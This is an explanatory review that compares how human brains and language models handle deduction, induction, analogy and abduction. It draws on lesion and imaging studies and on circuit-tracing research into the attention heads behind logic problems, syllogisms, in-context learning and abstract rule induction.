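A better design would have the same people find rules and draw deductions with both number lists and sentences. Content can matter even within a single type of reasoning. In *The interaction of process and domain in prefrontal cortex during inductive reasoning*, twenty adults looked for the rule behind a series of letters in different places on a screen. Rules about geometric figures engaged the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, while rules about word categories engaged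 it only on the left. Some of the activity therefore went with finding a rule, and some with the subject of the rule.

Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence, because it can show that a region is necessary for a task and not just active during it. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, recruited 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain. In the analogy test, participants chose which of two sets of coloured numbers followed the same rule as another set. In the deduction test, they judged comparisons such as "Ana is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cara, so Ana is taller than Cara". Some of the deduction problems were indeterminate, meaning that the premises didn't settle the answer. Average scores were as follows:

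| Group | Analogy | All deduction | Indeterminate deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 79% | 83% | 76% |
| Left frontal damage | 73% | 76% | 66% |
| Right frontal damage | 63% | 68% | 48% |

People with right frontal damage did significantly worse than people with left frontal damage on analogy and on indeterminate deduction, but not on deduction overall. Mole and colleagues mapped the damage that went with low scores and found mostly right frontal areas for both tests, and similar areas for a standard intelligence test. The deduction areas were further forward and more spread out than the analogy areas. They suggest that the odd-one-out analogies and the indeterminate deductions both require people to keep several unfamiliar things in mind at once.

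Analogy and deduction look similar in these patients. But both tests were about relations between items, so the overlap could be due to their similar content. The separation between induction and deduction in the fMRI study could likewise be due to differences in content.

Deduction may not have a single location either. *Deductive-reasoning brain networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combined 38 articles with inconsistent findings and mainly identified areas on the left side of the brain, whereas the patients' results point to the right. The kind of deduction may partly explain this difference. *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning* (Wu, 2026) cites the neuroscientist Vinod Goel's 2007 analysis of 28 imaging studies. Deductions about relations, such as who is taller, mostly engaged the right parietal cortex, while deductions about categories engaged left frontal areas. Goel concluded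 that the brain has no single system for deduction.

### Differences of degree

If deduction has no single location, its examples might still have something else in common. Wu, a philosopher, proposes that reasoning types differ in how much they demand of the way a mind or machine represents information. There are four demands:

- Operability means that the system can change one part of a representation and leave the rest alone, as in going from "all dogs are mammals" to "all cats are mammals".
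- Consistency means that a term keeps the same meaning throughout a chain of reasoning.
- Structural preservation means that relations survive each step. If all A are B and all B are C, the system must not lose the link from A to C.
- Compositionality means that the arrangement of the parts affects the meaning, so that "all dogs are mammals" differs from "all mammals are dogs".

Induction needs only a little operability, since a person can generalise from rough similarities. Analogy also needs some structural preservation, to carry relations from one case to another. Causal reasoning needs consistency as well. Deduction needs all four properties in full, because a small change of meaning halfway through can make an argument invalid. Wu therefore puts the main boundary between deduction and the less demanding kinds of reasoning. Wu's scale doesn't include abduction as a separate category.

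This proposal and the idea of separate mechanisms predict different results. Wu suggests testing people with a word such as "bank", whose sense shifts slightly between premises, and expects this to harm deduction but largely spare induction. Deduction needs everything that induction needs, so the four demands give no reason to expect the opposite pattern and could not explain a double dissociation.

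However, Wu's ranking covers only typical examples of each type. In the list task, a person trying to discover the rule "rotate the list by three elements" has to separate the digits, keep track of their order and test exactly the same rule on the next list. This is induction, but it seems to need most of what Wu reserves for deduction. The demands may depend more on the problem than on the type of inference. A researcher studying a language model could rate each problem on the four demands, then check whether those ratings are better than the labels "deduction" and "induction" at predicting which components the model uses.

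### When psychological labels don't fit the brain

Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with labels such as "memory", "attention" and "language". They use the term "cognitive ontology" for a list of mental functions and the relations between them. Since the mid-2000s, they have debated whether the list they inherited from psychology fits the brain.

Researchers often infer a mental process from activity in a brain region, but as the psychologist Russell Poldrack emphasised in 2006, that inference is weak if many other processes activate the same region. Suppose a region is active in 80% of deduction experiments and 60% of other experiments. If there is a 50% chance that a participant is doing deduction, seeing the region active raises that chance only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The same calculation applies to an attention head that is active during deduction and most other tasks.

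Relabelling the region doesn't always help. In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston discussed an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe that some researchers had linked specifically to written words. The area is also active in tasks that involve no reading, such as naming pictures. Price and Friston proposed a broader label, "sensorimotor integration", to cover everything the area does. But such a broad label does little to explain what the area contributes to reading.

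In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that overlap of this kind is normal. On his theory of neural reuse, evolution and learning put existing brain regions to new uses, so a typical region takes part in tasks from many domains, and tasks differ less in which regions they use than in how those regions work together. The theory matters for studies that use brain networks as a template for language models. It also matters for studies that only count shared components, because the attention heads that two circuits share may work together differently in each.

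## Tracing the circuits behind deduction

A model may use the parts of a deduction circuit only for deduction, or it may also use them in many other tasks to find a word, copy it, suppress it or choose between two options. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by tracing deductive problems alone. They also need to trace a comparison task that requires the same operations but no deduction, and check whether the same attention heads perform them.

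### A problem with two rules

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, traced circuits in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, which have roughly 7, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used short logic problems such as this one:

- Rules: P or Q implies R. S implies T.
- Facts: P is true. Q is false. S is true.
- Question: What is the truth value of R?

Each prompt began with a few solved problems, so the models answered with a short proof, such as "P is true. P or Q implies R. R is true." The researchers studied the moment just before the model writes "P". By then it must have found the rule about R, ignored the rule about T, and picked the fact that makes the right rule apply. When the models got an "or" problem wrong, the mistake always began with this first word.

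To find the heads involved, the researchers copied each prompt but asked about T instead of R, which changed the correct first word from "P" to "S". They patched the output of one head at a time from the T prompt into the R prompt. A score of 0 meant the model still favoured "P" as strongly as before, and a score of 1 meant it favoured "S" as strongly as it did on the T prompt. Only a few heads had a large effect. The feed-forward layers had little effect, apart from the first, which seems to do some basic processing of each token.

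They also patched the parts of each head separately. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. It then copies a value from those positions. If patching the query changes the answer, the answer depends on where the head attends. If the answer changes only when they patch the value, the head attends to the same place in both prompts, and the answer depends on the information stored there.

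### From the question to the first word

In Gemma-2-9B, Hong and colleagues sorted 13 heads into four groups, which act roughly in this order:

1. Four rule-locating heads work at the letter R in the question. They attend to the R at the end of the first rule. One of them, head 19.11 (layer 19, head 11), puts more than 85% of its attention there. Patching its query has a large effect, because the query determines which rule it finds.
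2. Three mover heads work at the final colon, where the model is about to answer. They attend to the question's R and copy what the rule-locating heads have stored there. For head 23.6, patching the value has a large effect, but patching the query or key doesn't.
3. Four fact-processing heads, also at the colon, attend to the relevant fact. Head 26.12 puts about 60% of its attention on "P is true".
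4. Two decision heads attend to the letter P itself, which becomes the first word of the proof. When the model answers correctly, head 30.9 puts about 80% of its attention there.

A head's attention pattern only suggests what the head does, so the researchers also made more specific changes to the prompts. In one test, they swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. When they patched in the keys from the swapped prompt, the rule-locating heads had the largest effect, as expected if they find a rule by matching its letter.

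In another test, on Mistral-7B, the researchers switched which of P and Q was true. Patching the keys that the fact-processing heads use moved the model about a third of the way towards "Q" (a score of 0.34). Patching the decision heads' keys did little, but patching one decision head's query at the colon gave a score of about 0.28. The decision heads therefore seem to get the truth values from the fact-processing heads, not directly from the facts.

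### How much the circuit explains

The researchers then checked whether these heads were enough. They ran the model on the R prompt but froze all the other heads, from the question's letter onwards, at their outputs from the T prompt. In the table below, 1 means the model favours the right answer as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it favours the T prompt's answer just as strongly.

| Heads left to work normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
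|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit accounts for almost all of the difference the question makes, and it needs all four groups. This doesn't show that the 13 heads could solve the problem alone, because the frozen heads still supply everything the two prompts have in common, including the facts and the format of the solved examples, and the feed-forward layers work normally. Hong and colleagues accept this, and define a reasoning circuit narrowly, as the parts that respond to the question and affect the answer.

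The experiment also explains only why the model writes "P", the fact to cite, not how it later concludes that R is true.

### Analogous but not identical

Hong and colleagues describe the mechanisms in the three models as "analogous but not identical". All three have the same four groups of heads, although the models differ in size and Mistral-7B comes from a different company than the two Gemma models. However, Mistral-7B has one head, 14.26, that both locates rules and processes facts. In Gemma-2-9B, the fact-processing heads mostly affect the output through the decision heads, while in Gemma-2-27B some of them affect it directly.

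Gemma-2-27B also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". When the researchers changed "or" to "and" in the relevant rule, patching these heads strongly affected which fact the model cited. The researchers gave the two smaller models only "or" problems, to make the task easier, and these problems didn't require distinguishing "or" from "and". They also analyzed the 27B model less thoroughly, because of the computation required. The results therefore don't establish that larger models develop a more logical mechanism.

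No one can calculate a Jaccard overlap between these circuits, because head 19.11 in one model has no counterpart in another. Calling them analogous depends on how we describe what the heads do, and a vaguer description makes a match easier to find. For example, "finds the relevant line" would fit heads in many models and tasks.

The researchers also trained a small, three-layer transformer only on these problems. It reached 100% accuracy but merged steps that the larger models keep separate. For questions about the simpler rule, a linear probe could already read the correct first word from the second layer's output more than 97% of the time. So a model can solve these problems without four separate groups of heads. Models trained on ordinary text may have these groups because each is also useful for other tasks, although the small model may have merged the steps because it had too few layers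 to keep them separate.

### Deduction or looking things up

The smaller models find a rule, move information, check facts and choose a letter, all of which a model would need to do to look up an entry in a table. A model can answer an "or" problem correctly by finding the rule that ends in R and naming whichever of its letters is true.

A good comparison task would keep this structure but remove the implication. For example, the prompt could say that Ann and Bo play for the Reds and Cy plays for the Blues, and that Ann and Cy are injured and Bo is fit. It would then ask which Reds player is injured. If the same 13 heads produce "Ann", they form a circuit for looking things up, which deduction also uses. If the task uses the rule-locating heads but not the fact-processing heads, the latter are more likely to be specific to deduction. The "and" and "or" heads also need a comparison task, such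 as one with instructions to bring a passport or a driving licence.

Hong and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse some heads within a single proof. After writing "P is true", the models use the rule-locating and decision heads again to write out the rule. This suggests that the heads retrieve whatever the next part of the proof requires.

### Cancelling a repeated word

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found a circuit for syllogisms that looks even less like a logical rule. They studied GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads, on prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C. B is the middle term, which links the two premises and should not appear in the conclusion.

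The model first tends towards the wrong answer. Since "A are B" appears earlier in the prompt, heads that continue repeated phrases favour B when "A are" comes up again. The model then corrects itself:

- Induction heads (5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2) match the second B to the first.
- Head 11.10 works at the position of C. It attends to the second B and writes a signal that makes B less likely. The researchers checked all 26 capital letters and found that this head generally lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to.
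- Later heads carry information to the end of the prompt. Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy C, and head 19.1 lowers the score of B further.

Disabling the circuit lowered the model's preference for C, and the circuit alone was enough to restore it fully. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters, and with "Each A is B" instead of "All A are B". Kim and colleagues describe it as internal error correction, and note that expert human reasoners would apply abstract rules instead.

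To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the second B with a new letter. This breaks the logical link between the premises but also removes the repetition, so it can't show whether head 11.10 responds to the link or the repetition. Chan and colleagues' results suggest testing an invalid counterpart, which could separate the two. In "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", B still appears twice and before C, but only B is a justified continuation. If the circuit still pushed the model towards C, it would be tracking repetition rather than validity.

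The results for other syllogisms suggest that word order matters more than logic. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms by checking whether the model preferred the correct final term to the middle term. The circuit was necessary and sufficient in all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%, but the model scored as low as 4% on others. Two of the forms have logically equivalent premises:

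| Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 84% |
| Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 43% |

"Some A are B" means the same as "Some B are A", but only a prompt with the first wording contains the phrase "A are B", which would encourage the model to write B after "some A are". A mechanism that represented the logical form of the premises would treat both wordings alike.

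### Interference from world knowledge

Kim and colleagues next replaced the letters with words. For syllogisms with true premises, such as "All men are humans", the circuit was still necessary and largely sufficient. For those with false premises, such as "All people are blond", disabling the circuit still harmed performance, but keeping only the circuit was no longer sufficient to fully restore the model's preference for the right answer.

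They also changed the first term, for example from "pilots" to another group. This should not affect whether the conclusion ends in the middle term or the final one. With letters, the change had almost no effect on the model's preference on average (0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.64). With words, it weakened the preference by 0.66 on average, but the effect varied greatly between syllogisms (standard deviation 1.27).

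Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads, which carry knowledge from training, interfere with the circuit. Changing the first term doesn't identify those heads, but it does show that word meaning affects the answer, so a circuit traced on letters may be only part of what the model uses on ordinary sentences.

The circuit also varied between models. Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters) showed a similar pattern of suppression. In two Qwen2.5 models, suppression occurred at the last word of the prompt instead of at C. The smaller Pythia models (70 and 160 million parameters) had no stable pattern and solved at most 21% of the problems in any of the three sets (letters, true premises and false premises).

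### The same heads without syllogisms

An earlier study of GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), makes it possible to compare individual heads. It traced the circuits behind two tasks that involve no syllogisms. The first task was to complete sentences such as "Maya and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Chan and colleagues put the circuit for this task, the name circuit, in their hypothetical model. The second task was to give the colour of one of three differently coloured objects listed in the prompt.

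Two heads from the syllogism circuit appear here with much the same functions. Head 19.1, which lowers the score of the middle term, also lowers the score of the repeated name. Head 15.14, which copies C, was the most important head for copying the right colour. These two heads are therefore not specific to deduction. Head 11.10 might be, and tracing the name task and the syllogisms with the same procedure would help settle whether it is.

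The name and colour tasks shared 25 of the 32 heads that either of them used, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. They differed mainly in how the model used repetition. It avoided the repeated name in the name task, but used the repeated object to find the answer in the colour task.

Merullo and colleagues then made four heads act in the colour task as they do in the name task, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads evidently form a unit that can help the model choose between options in different kinds of text. Since two tasks this different can have an overlap of 0.78, a similar overlap between two deductive tasks would not be enough to show that deduction has its own mechanism.

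### Reasoning in many written steps

Both deduction circuits explain how a model produces a single word. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Nguyen, Dang and Inoue studied models that write out a chain of deductions. At each step the model selects a known fact, determines whether another is needed, and selects a rule to apply. For example, it might combine "L is true" with "If L then B" to add B to its list of known facts.

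The researchers changed one element of the prompt at a time and patched heads at two places. Heads that mattered at the changed text had a reading role, and heads that mattered just before the model made its choice had a decision role. Five kinds of change gave ten roles:

| What the researchers changed | Reading role | Decision role |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Read the fact | Select a premise |
| The conditions of a rule | Read the conditions | Match them to known facts |
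| The content of a rule | Read the content | Select a rule by its content |
| The premise already selected | Read that premise | Select a rule that fits it |
| The order of steps in the solved examples | Read the order | Follow the order |

In all five models tested, reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than decision heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads 10.2 and 12.3 pass on information about a rule's conditions. This affects heads 14.23 and 13.4, which match the conditions to known facts. Heads that select rules and premises appear from layer 17 onwards. Many heads have several roles. Heads 10.1 and 10.2 read both the rules and the selected premise, and head 17.24 helps to select both premises and rules.

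For each decision role, about 3% of the attention heads accounted for most of the model's behaviour. Rule selection was concentrated in especially few heads. On prompts with a changed rule or premise, a single head in Llama-3.1-8B restored more than 30% of the original preference, and the best head in Qwen3-8B restored more than 20%. Reading was mostly spread over more heads, probably because several heads carry the same information and can replace one another.

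Nguyen and colleagues also compared three prompt styles, one in symbolic notation and two in plainer English. Among the top five heads for each role, at least three were the same across styles for all ten roles in Llama-3.1-8B and for seven of the ten in Qwen3-8B. Differences appeared as they included more heads, up to the top 27:

- For selecting a premise or a rule, the styles mostly shared 80–100% of the heads.
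- For most reading roles, they shared roughly 40–70%.
- For reading the order of steps, the figure fell below 50%.

These percentages are shares of a single set of heads, so the Jaccard scores are lower. An overlap of 80% gives a score of 0.67, and an overlap of 40% gives 0.25. These scores are still far above chance, since two random sets of 27 heads from Llama's 1,024 would share less than one head on average.

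This partly meets the requirement that a deduction circuit should stay the same across formats. However, all three styles involve listing the known facts, choosing a premise and then naming a rule, so they vary the wording more than the format. Syllogisms and proofs without numbered rules would be a harder test.

### What fails when the heads are removed

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the most important heads for selecting premises, selecting rules and matching conditions, again about 3% of the total. Before the removal, Llama-3.1-8B got about half of its reasoning steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%. Afterwards, both got less than 1% right. Most of their answers still had the correct format, so the drop wasn't just a failure to follow it. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did much less damage.

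In one example from phi-4, another of the models, the prompt included the fact that Rex was a "jompus" and rules about made-up creatures. With the heads removed, the model concluded that Rex was a "numpus", but the rule it cited was only that numpuses are fruity. It then copied "numpus" correctly into its list of known facts. The model could still do some copying, but it no longer used the content of the rules.

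For comparison, the researchers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Removing all the heads reduced performance less on MMLU than on the deductive problems, but the drop was not negligible and varied between models. The researchers conclude that the heads are particularly important for deduction but "not exclusive to" it.

MMLU is a weak comparison, though. A model can answer many MMLU questions from what it learned in training, while every deductive problem here required it to find facts and rules in the prompt. Heads that read and select text would produce the same pattern even if they had nothing to do with deduction. A fairer comparison would be a prompt of similar length that lists 20 shop orders and asks which customer bought two lamps. The researchers also set heads to zero, which can disrupt a model by giving later layers inputs they never received in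 training.

### How training changes the mechanism

All of these experiments looked at models after training. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead varied how they trained small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads. The task was transitive inference, as in "A is larger than B, and B is larger than C, so A is larger than C". Seven images had a hidden order from A to G, and the model had to say which of two images ranked higher.

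When the order stayed the same throughout training, the model learned it from neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C. It then ranked pairs it had never compared, such as B and E, and was more accurate when the two images were further apart in the order. People and animals show the same pattern. Inside the model, the main direction of variation arranged pairs by how far apart their images were.

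In another version, the order changed with every prompt, and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs. During training, the question was always about one of the listed pairs. The model learned to use induction heads to find that pair and copy its label. Among pairs that weren't neighbours, it did better than chance only on those that included A or G. Those pairs required no chain of reasoning, because A is the larger image in every pair that includes it.

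Geerts and colleagues found two ways to make the second kind of model generalise. They either included questions about distant pairs in training or first trained the model on linear regression, which means finding a linear relationship between numbers in the prompt. Regression gave the model no practice with rankings, but the model then solved the ranking problems without induction heads. The researchers think regression encourages a model to give each item a score on a single scale. Once B has a higher score than E, the model can compare them without going through C and D.

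The failure to generalise wasn't a logical mistake. If A beats B and B beats C, it follows that A beats C only if the relation is transitive, and training on neighbouring pairs doesn't show the model that it is. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

Still, the experiment shows that networks with the same architecture can answer comparison questions by copying a label or by comparing positions on a scale, depending on their training. The researchers looked inside only these small networks, so it is unclear which mechanism a large language model uses.

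They did test several large models by asking them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. All but the smallest did better with the number line, especially when the order in the prompt contradicted real sizes, for example by ranking a goldfish as larger than a whale. This fits the idea that the models can use a scale, but the circle may also have misled them, since a circle has no largest item.

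If large models do use a scale for transitive inference, a natural task to compare it with is judging which of two dates is later or which of two prices is higher, since this requires no chain of premises. If the model used the same attention heads for both tasks, it would be treating a deduction about size as a comparison of quantities.

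## Tracing the circuits behind induction and abduction

Induction heads only copy, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, so their name misleadingly suggests that they are the obvious place to look for inductive reasoning in a language model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains the name as an analogy: someone who has seen B follow A might infer that B will follow A again.

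### How an induction head copies

Copying takes two heads in different layers. In a text of the form "A B … A", they work as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and stores that token's identity. The position of B now carries the information that A came just before.
2. The induction head works at the second A. Its query matches positions whose stored previous token is A, so it attends to B and raises B's score as the next token.

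*What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes that no part of this circuit depends on what the tokens mean. Researchers therefore find induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence twice. During the repeat, they measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time.

An induction head applies a rule already in its weights, that whatever followed a token before will follow it again, rather than inferring a rule from cases. It does so after a single example. Someone drawing beans from a bag, by contrast, could reach a different rule if the beans were different. A copying head also can't supply an answer that is missing from the prompt. To continue "3 gives 9, 5 gives 15, 8 gives", a model needs 24, which doesn't appear in the prompt. Predicting the next case directly from past ones is also a kind of induction, so the name is partly justified, but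 the head performs a very limited form of it.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that some of these heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that such heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to do better later on. Their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

### The heads that carry a task

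Later work found a different set of heads behind a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. To complete "France: Paris, Australia:", a model has to identify the task as naming capitals. Researchers can average the output of each of these heads over many such prompts, then add the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model name capitals without useful examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most important heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. But some of them don't act like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

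In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

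In seven models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no heads in common. In the other models, the two sets shared 5–15% of their heads. But the scores used to rank the heads were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, and induction heads ranked about as high as function-vector heads.

Some induction heads are also strong function-vector heads, which complicates the ablation results. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. But when they left the overlapping heads intact, disabling the remaining induction heads was about as harmful as disabling random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy severely when the top induction heads were left intact.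 Earlier studies may therefore have attributed to induction heads an effect that comes from a few heads that do both.

Which heads matter more also depends on how learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This makes sense if names and phrases recur in long texts, since a model can predict the repeats by copying.

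In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Function-vector heads are better candidates for induction because they carry information about what the examples have in common. But a model has already learned many capitals and antonyms, so it may only be using the examples to select a familiar relation, which is easier than forming a new rule.

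### Learning to add one

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested six models on a rule the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The prompts contained false sums such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". A model that has inferred the rule, which is to add one to the true sum, answers 7. In the main accuracy test, the right answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't copy it. All six had some success and improved with more examples.

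In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers traced the extra step to three groups of heads. They think the groups work like this:

1. At the answer "3" in the first sum, one group registers that it differs from the expected "2".
2. At the final equals sign, six "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers and write "add one" into the residual stream.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to produce the answer.

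The researchers tested the six heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. No single head implements the whole rule. For an input x, head 39.7 raises the score of x + 1, head 24.9 lowers the score of x, and head 32.1 raises the scores of all digits above x.

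The same six heads helped with tasks that involve no addition, such as moving each letter two places along the alphabet. They also helped when the examples shifted every multiple-choice answer by one letter. We would expect a real mechanism for induction to be reused across content in this way. But every task involved a shift, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism covers other rules.

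Addition in base 8 shows one of its limits. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so 25 + 16 is 43, two more than the ordinary sum of 41, while 60 + 16 is still 76. The model has to adjust the ordinary sum only when a digit carries over. It could infer "add two" but had trouble inferring when to do so, and it failed to adjust the sum correctly in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

### Copying a role instead of a word

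Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied rules about sameness. In an ABA rule, the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB rule, it repeats the second. The researchers used random tokens, but ordinary words show the idea:

| Rule | Two examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup road cup, leaf nine leaf | salt bird | salt |
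| ABB | road cup cup, nine leaf leaf | bird salt | salt |

Llama-3.1-70B got 95% of such problems right after two examples. The ABA and ABB prompts have the same answer, "salt", so patching between them can help show whether a head carries the word itself or its role. If a researcher patches a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt and the head carries the word "salt", the answer should stay the same. If the head carries the role of the missing word (a repeat of the second item), the answer should switch to "bird". For heads that carry the word itself, Yang and colleagues used two prompts with the same rule but swapped the last two words.

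They found three kinds of head, in roughly this order:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. They attend to the matching item and record the third item's role.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the examples and predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

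Ablation supported all three. As the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the model's heads were disabled. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the outputs of the first two kinds of head to tell the two rules apart. It was right more than 98% of the time on tokens it had never seen, although the outputs still carried some information about particular tokens.

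Yang and colleagues then tested 12 more models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did worse and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

This is much closer to inferring a rule than ordinary copying is, because the answer depends on a pattern across several words. Even so, the middle stage resembles copying. In a test with longer rules such as AABA, the symbolic induction heads mainly matched items by their place within an example. They seem to predict the role that filled the same place before. Most of the generalising happens in the first stage, when the model represents the words by their roles.

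Symbolic induction heads are different from ordinary induction heads, despite the name. Across all the heads in Llama-3.1-70B, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with ordinary induction scores, but 0.86 with function-vector scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. But they calculated the function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so the result doesn't show that the same heads perform other tasks.

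Inferring "add one" and inferring "repeat the first item" are both induction, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest that they may use different heads. In Llama-2-7B, their function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that earlier researchers had found were all before layer 20. Someone would have to trace both tasks in one model to find out.

### Whether other tasks use the same heads

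Yang and colleagues also tested two kinds of analogy in Llama-3.1-70B. In letter-string problems, if "i j k" becomes "i j l", then "w x y" becomes "w x z". In verbal problems, the model had to continue a series of synonyms or antonyms. Both tasks showed the same three stages, but not always the same heads. The table gives the correlations between heads' scores on different problems:

| Problems compared | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
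|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB rules | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Next letter and previous letter | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Antonyms and synonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Sameness rules and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Sameness rules and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

If the sameness rules count as induction, some of the same heads served both induction and analogy, most clearly the symbolic induction heads. But the reasoning type poorly predicted which heads mattered. For symbolic induction heads, antonyms and synonyms had a strong negative correlation, even though both are verbal analogies, while verbal analogies as a group correlated positively with the sameness rules.

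These correlations are weaker evidence than ablating one task's heads and testing the model on another task. All three tasks also had the same format, with two complete examples and an unfinished third, so some of the shared heads may only handle that format. A better comparison would include a deductive task in the same format.

### Explaining facts about an invented world

There is far less work on abduction, and most of it measures only models' answers. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces InAbHyD, a benchmark of more than 2,000 problems about invented worlds. Each world is a tree of made-up categories. The prompt describes their members and properties but omits one or more facts, and the model must propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Because the categories are fictional, the model can't rely on learned facts about real ones.

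Simple versions of the three kinds of problem look like this:

| Type | The world | Observations | Best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Amy, Sally and Polly are wumpuses. | Amy, Sally and Polly are cute. | All wumpuses are cute. |
| Abduction | All wumpuses are cute, hairy and slow. | Amy is cute, hairy and slow. | Amy is a wumpus. |
| Both | Amy, Sally and Polly are wumpuses. | Amy, Sally and Polly are jompuses. | All wumpuses are jompuses. |

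An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the simplest explanation. A quality score measures how close an answer comes to the simplest one:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

A "use" is a step in which a hypothesis helps to derive an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. In the induction problem above, "all wumpuses are cute" explains three observations, so its quality is 3/3, or 1. If a model instead repeated the observations as three separate hypotheses, each would explain only itself, and the quality would be 1/3.

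Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4. With one hidden fact and the simplest trees, all seven generally scored above 80% on all three kinds of problem. With several hidden facts, most models' scores fell from above 80% to below 50% when the tree grew from one level to two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than Llama-3-70B, but they too found valid explanations more often than the simplest ones. Common mistakes included reversing a relation ("all mammals are cats") and restating the observations.

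The type of reasoning made some difference. On the deepest trees with one hidden fact, Gemma-3-27B gave a valid answer to nearly 50% of the abductive problems but only about 10% of those that required both induction and abduction. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can solve the abductive problems by searching for a category with the right property, without understanding the rest of the tree. A circuit traced on these problems might therefore carry out this search.

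### A fixed preference for one level

An exploratory experiment from 2026 suggests an even simpler strategy. It used problems adapted from InAbHyD in which several answers were technically correct but one was best. Suppose the prompt establishes that Fae is a tiger, tigers are felines and felines are mammals. The best answer was the nearer category (feline) in one-hop problems and the broader one (mammal) in two-hop problems. For most of the models, the accuracies on one-hop and two-hop problems added up to about 100%.

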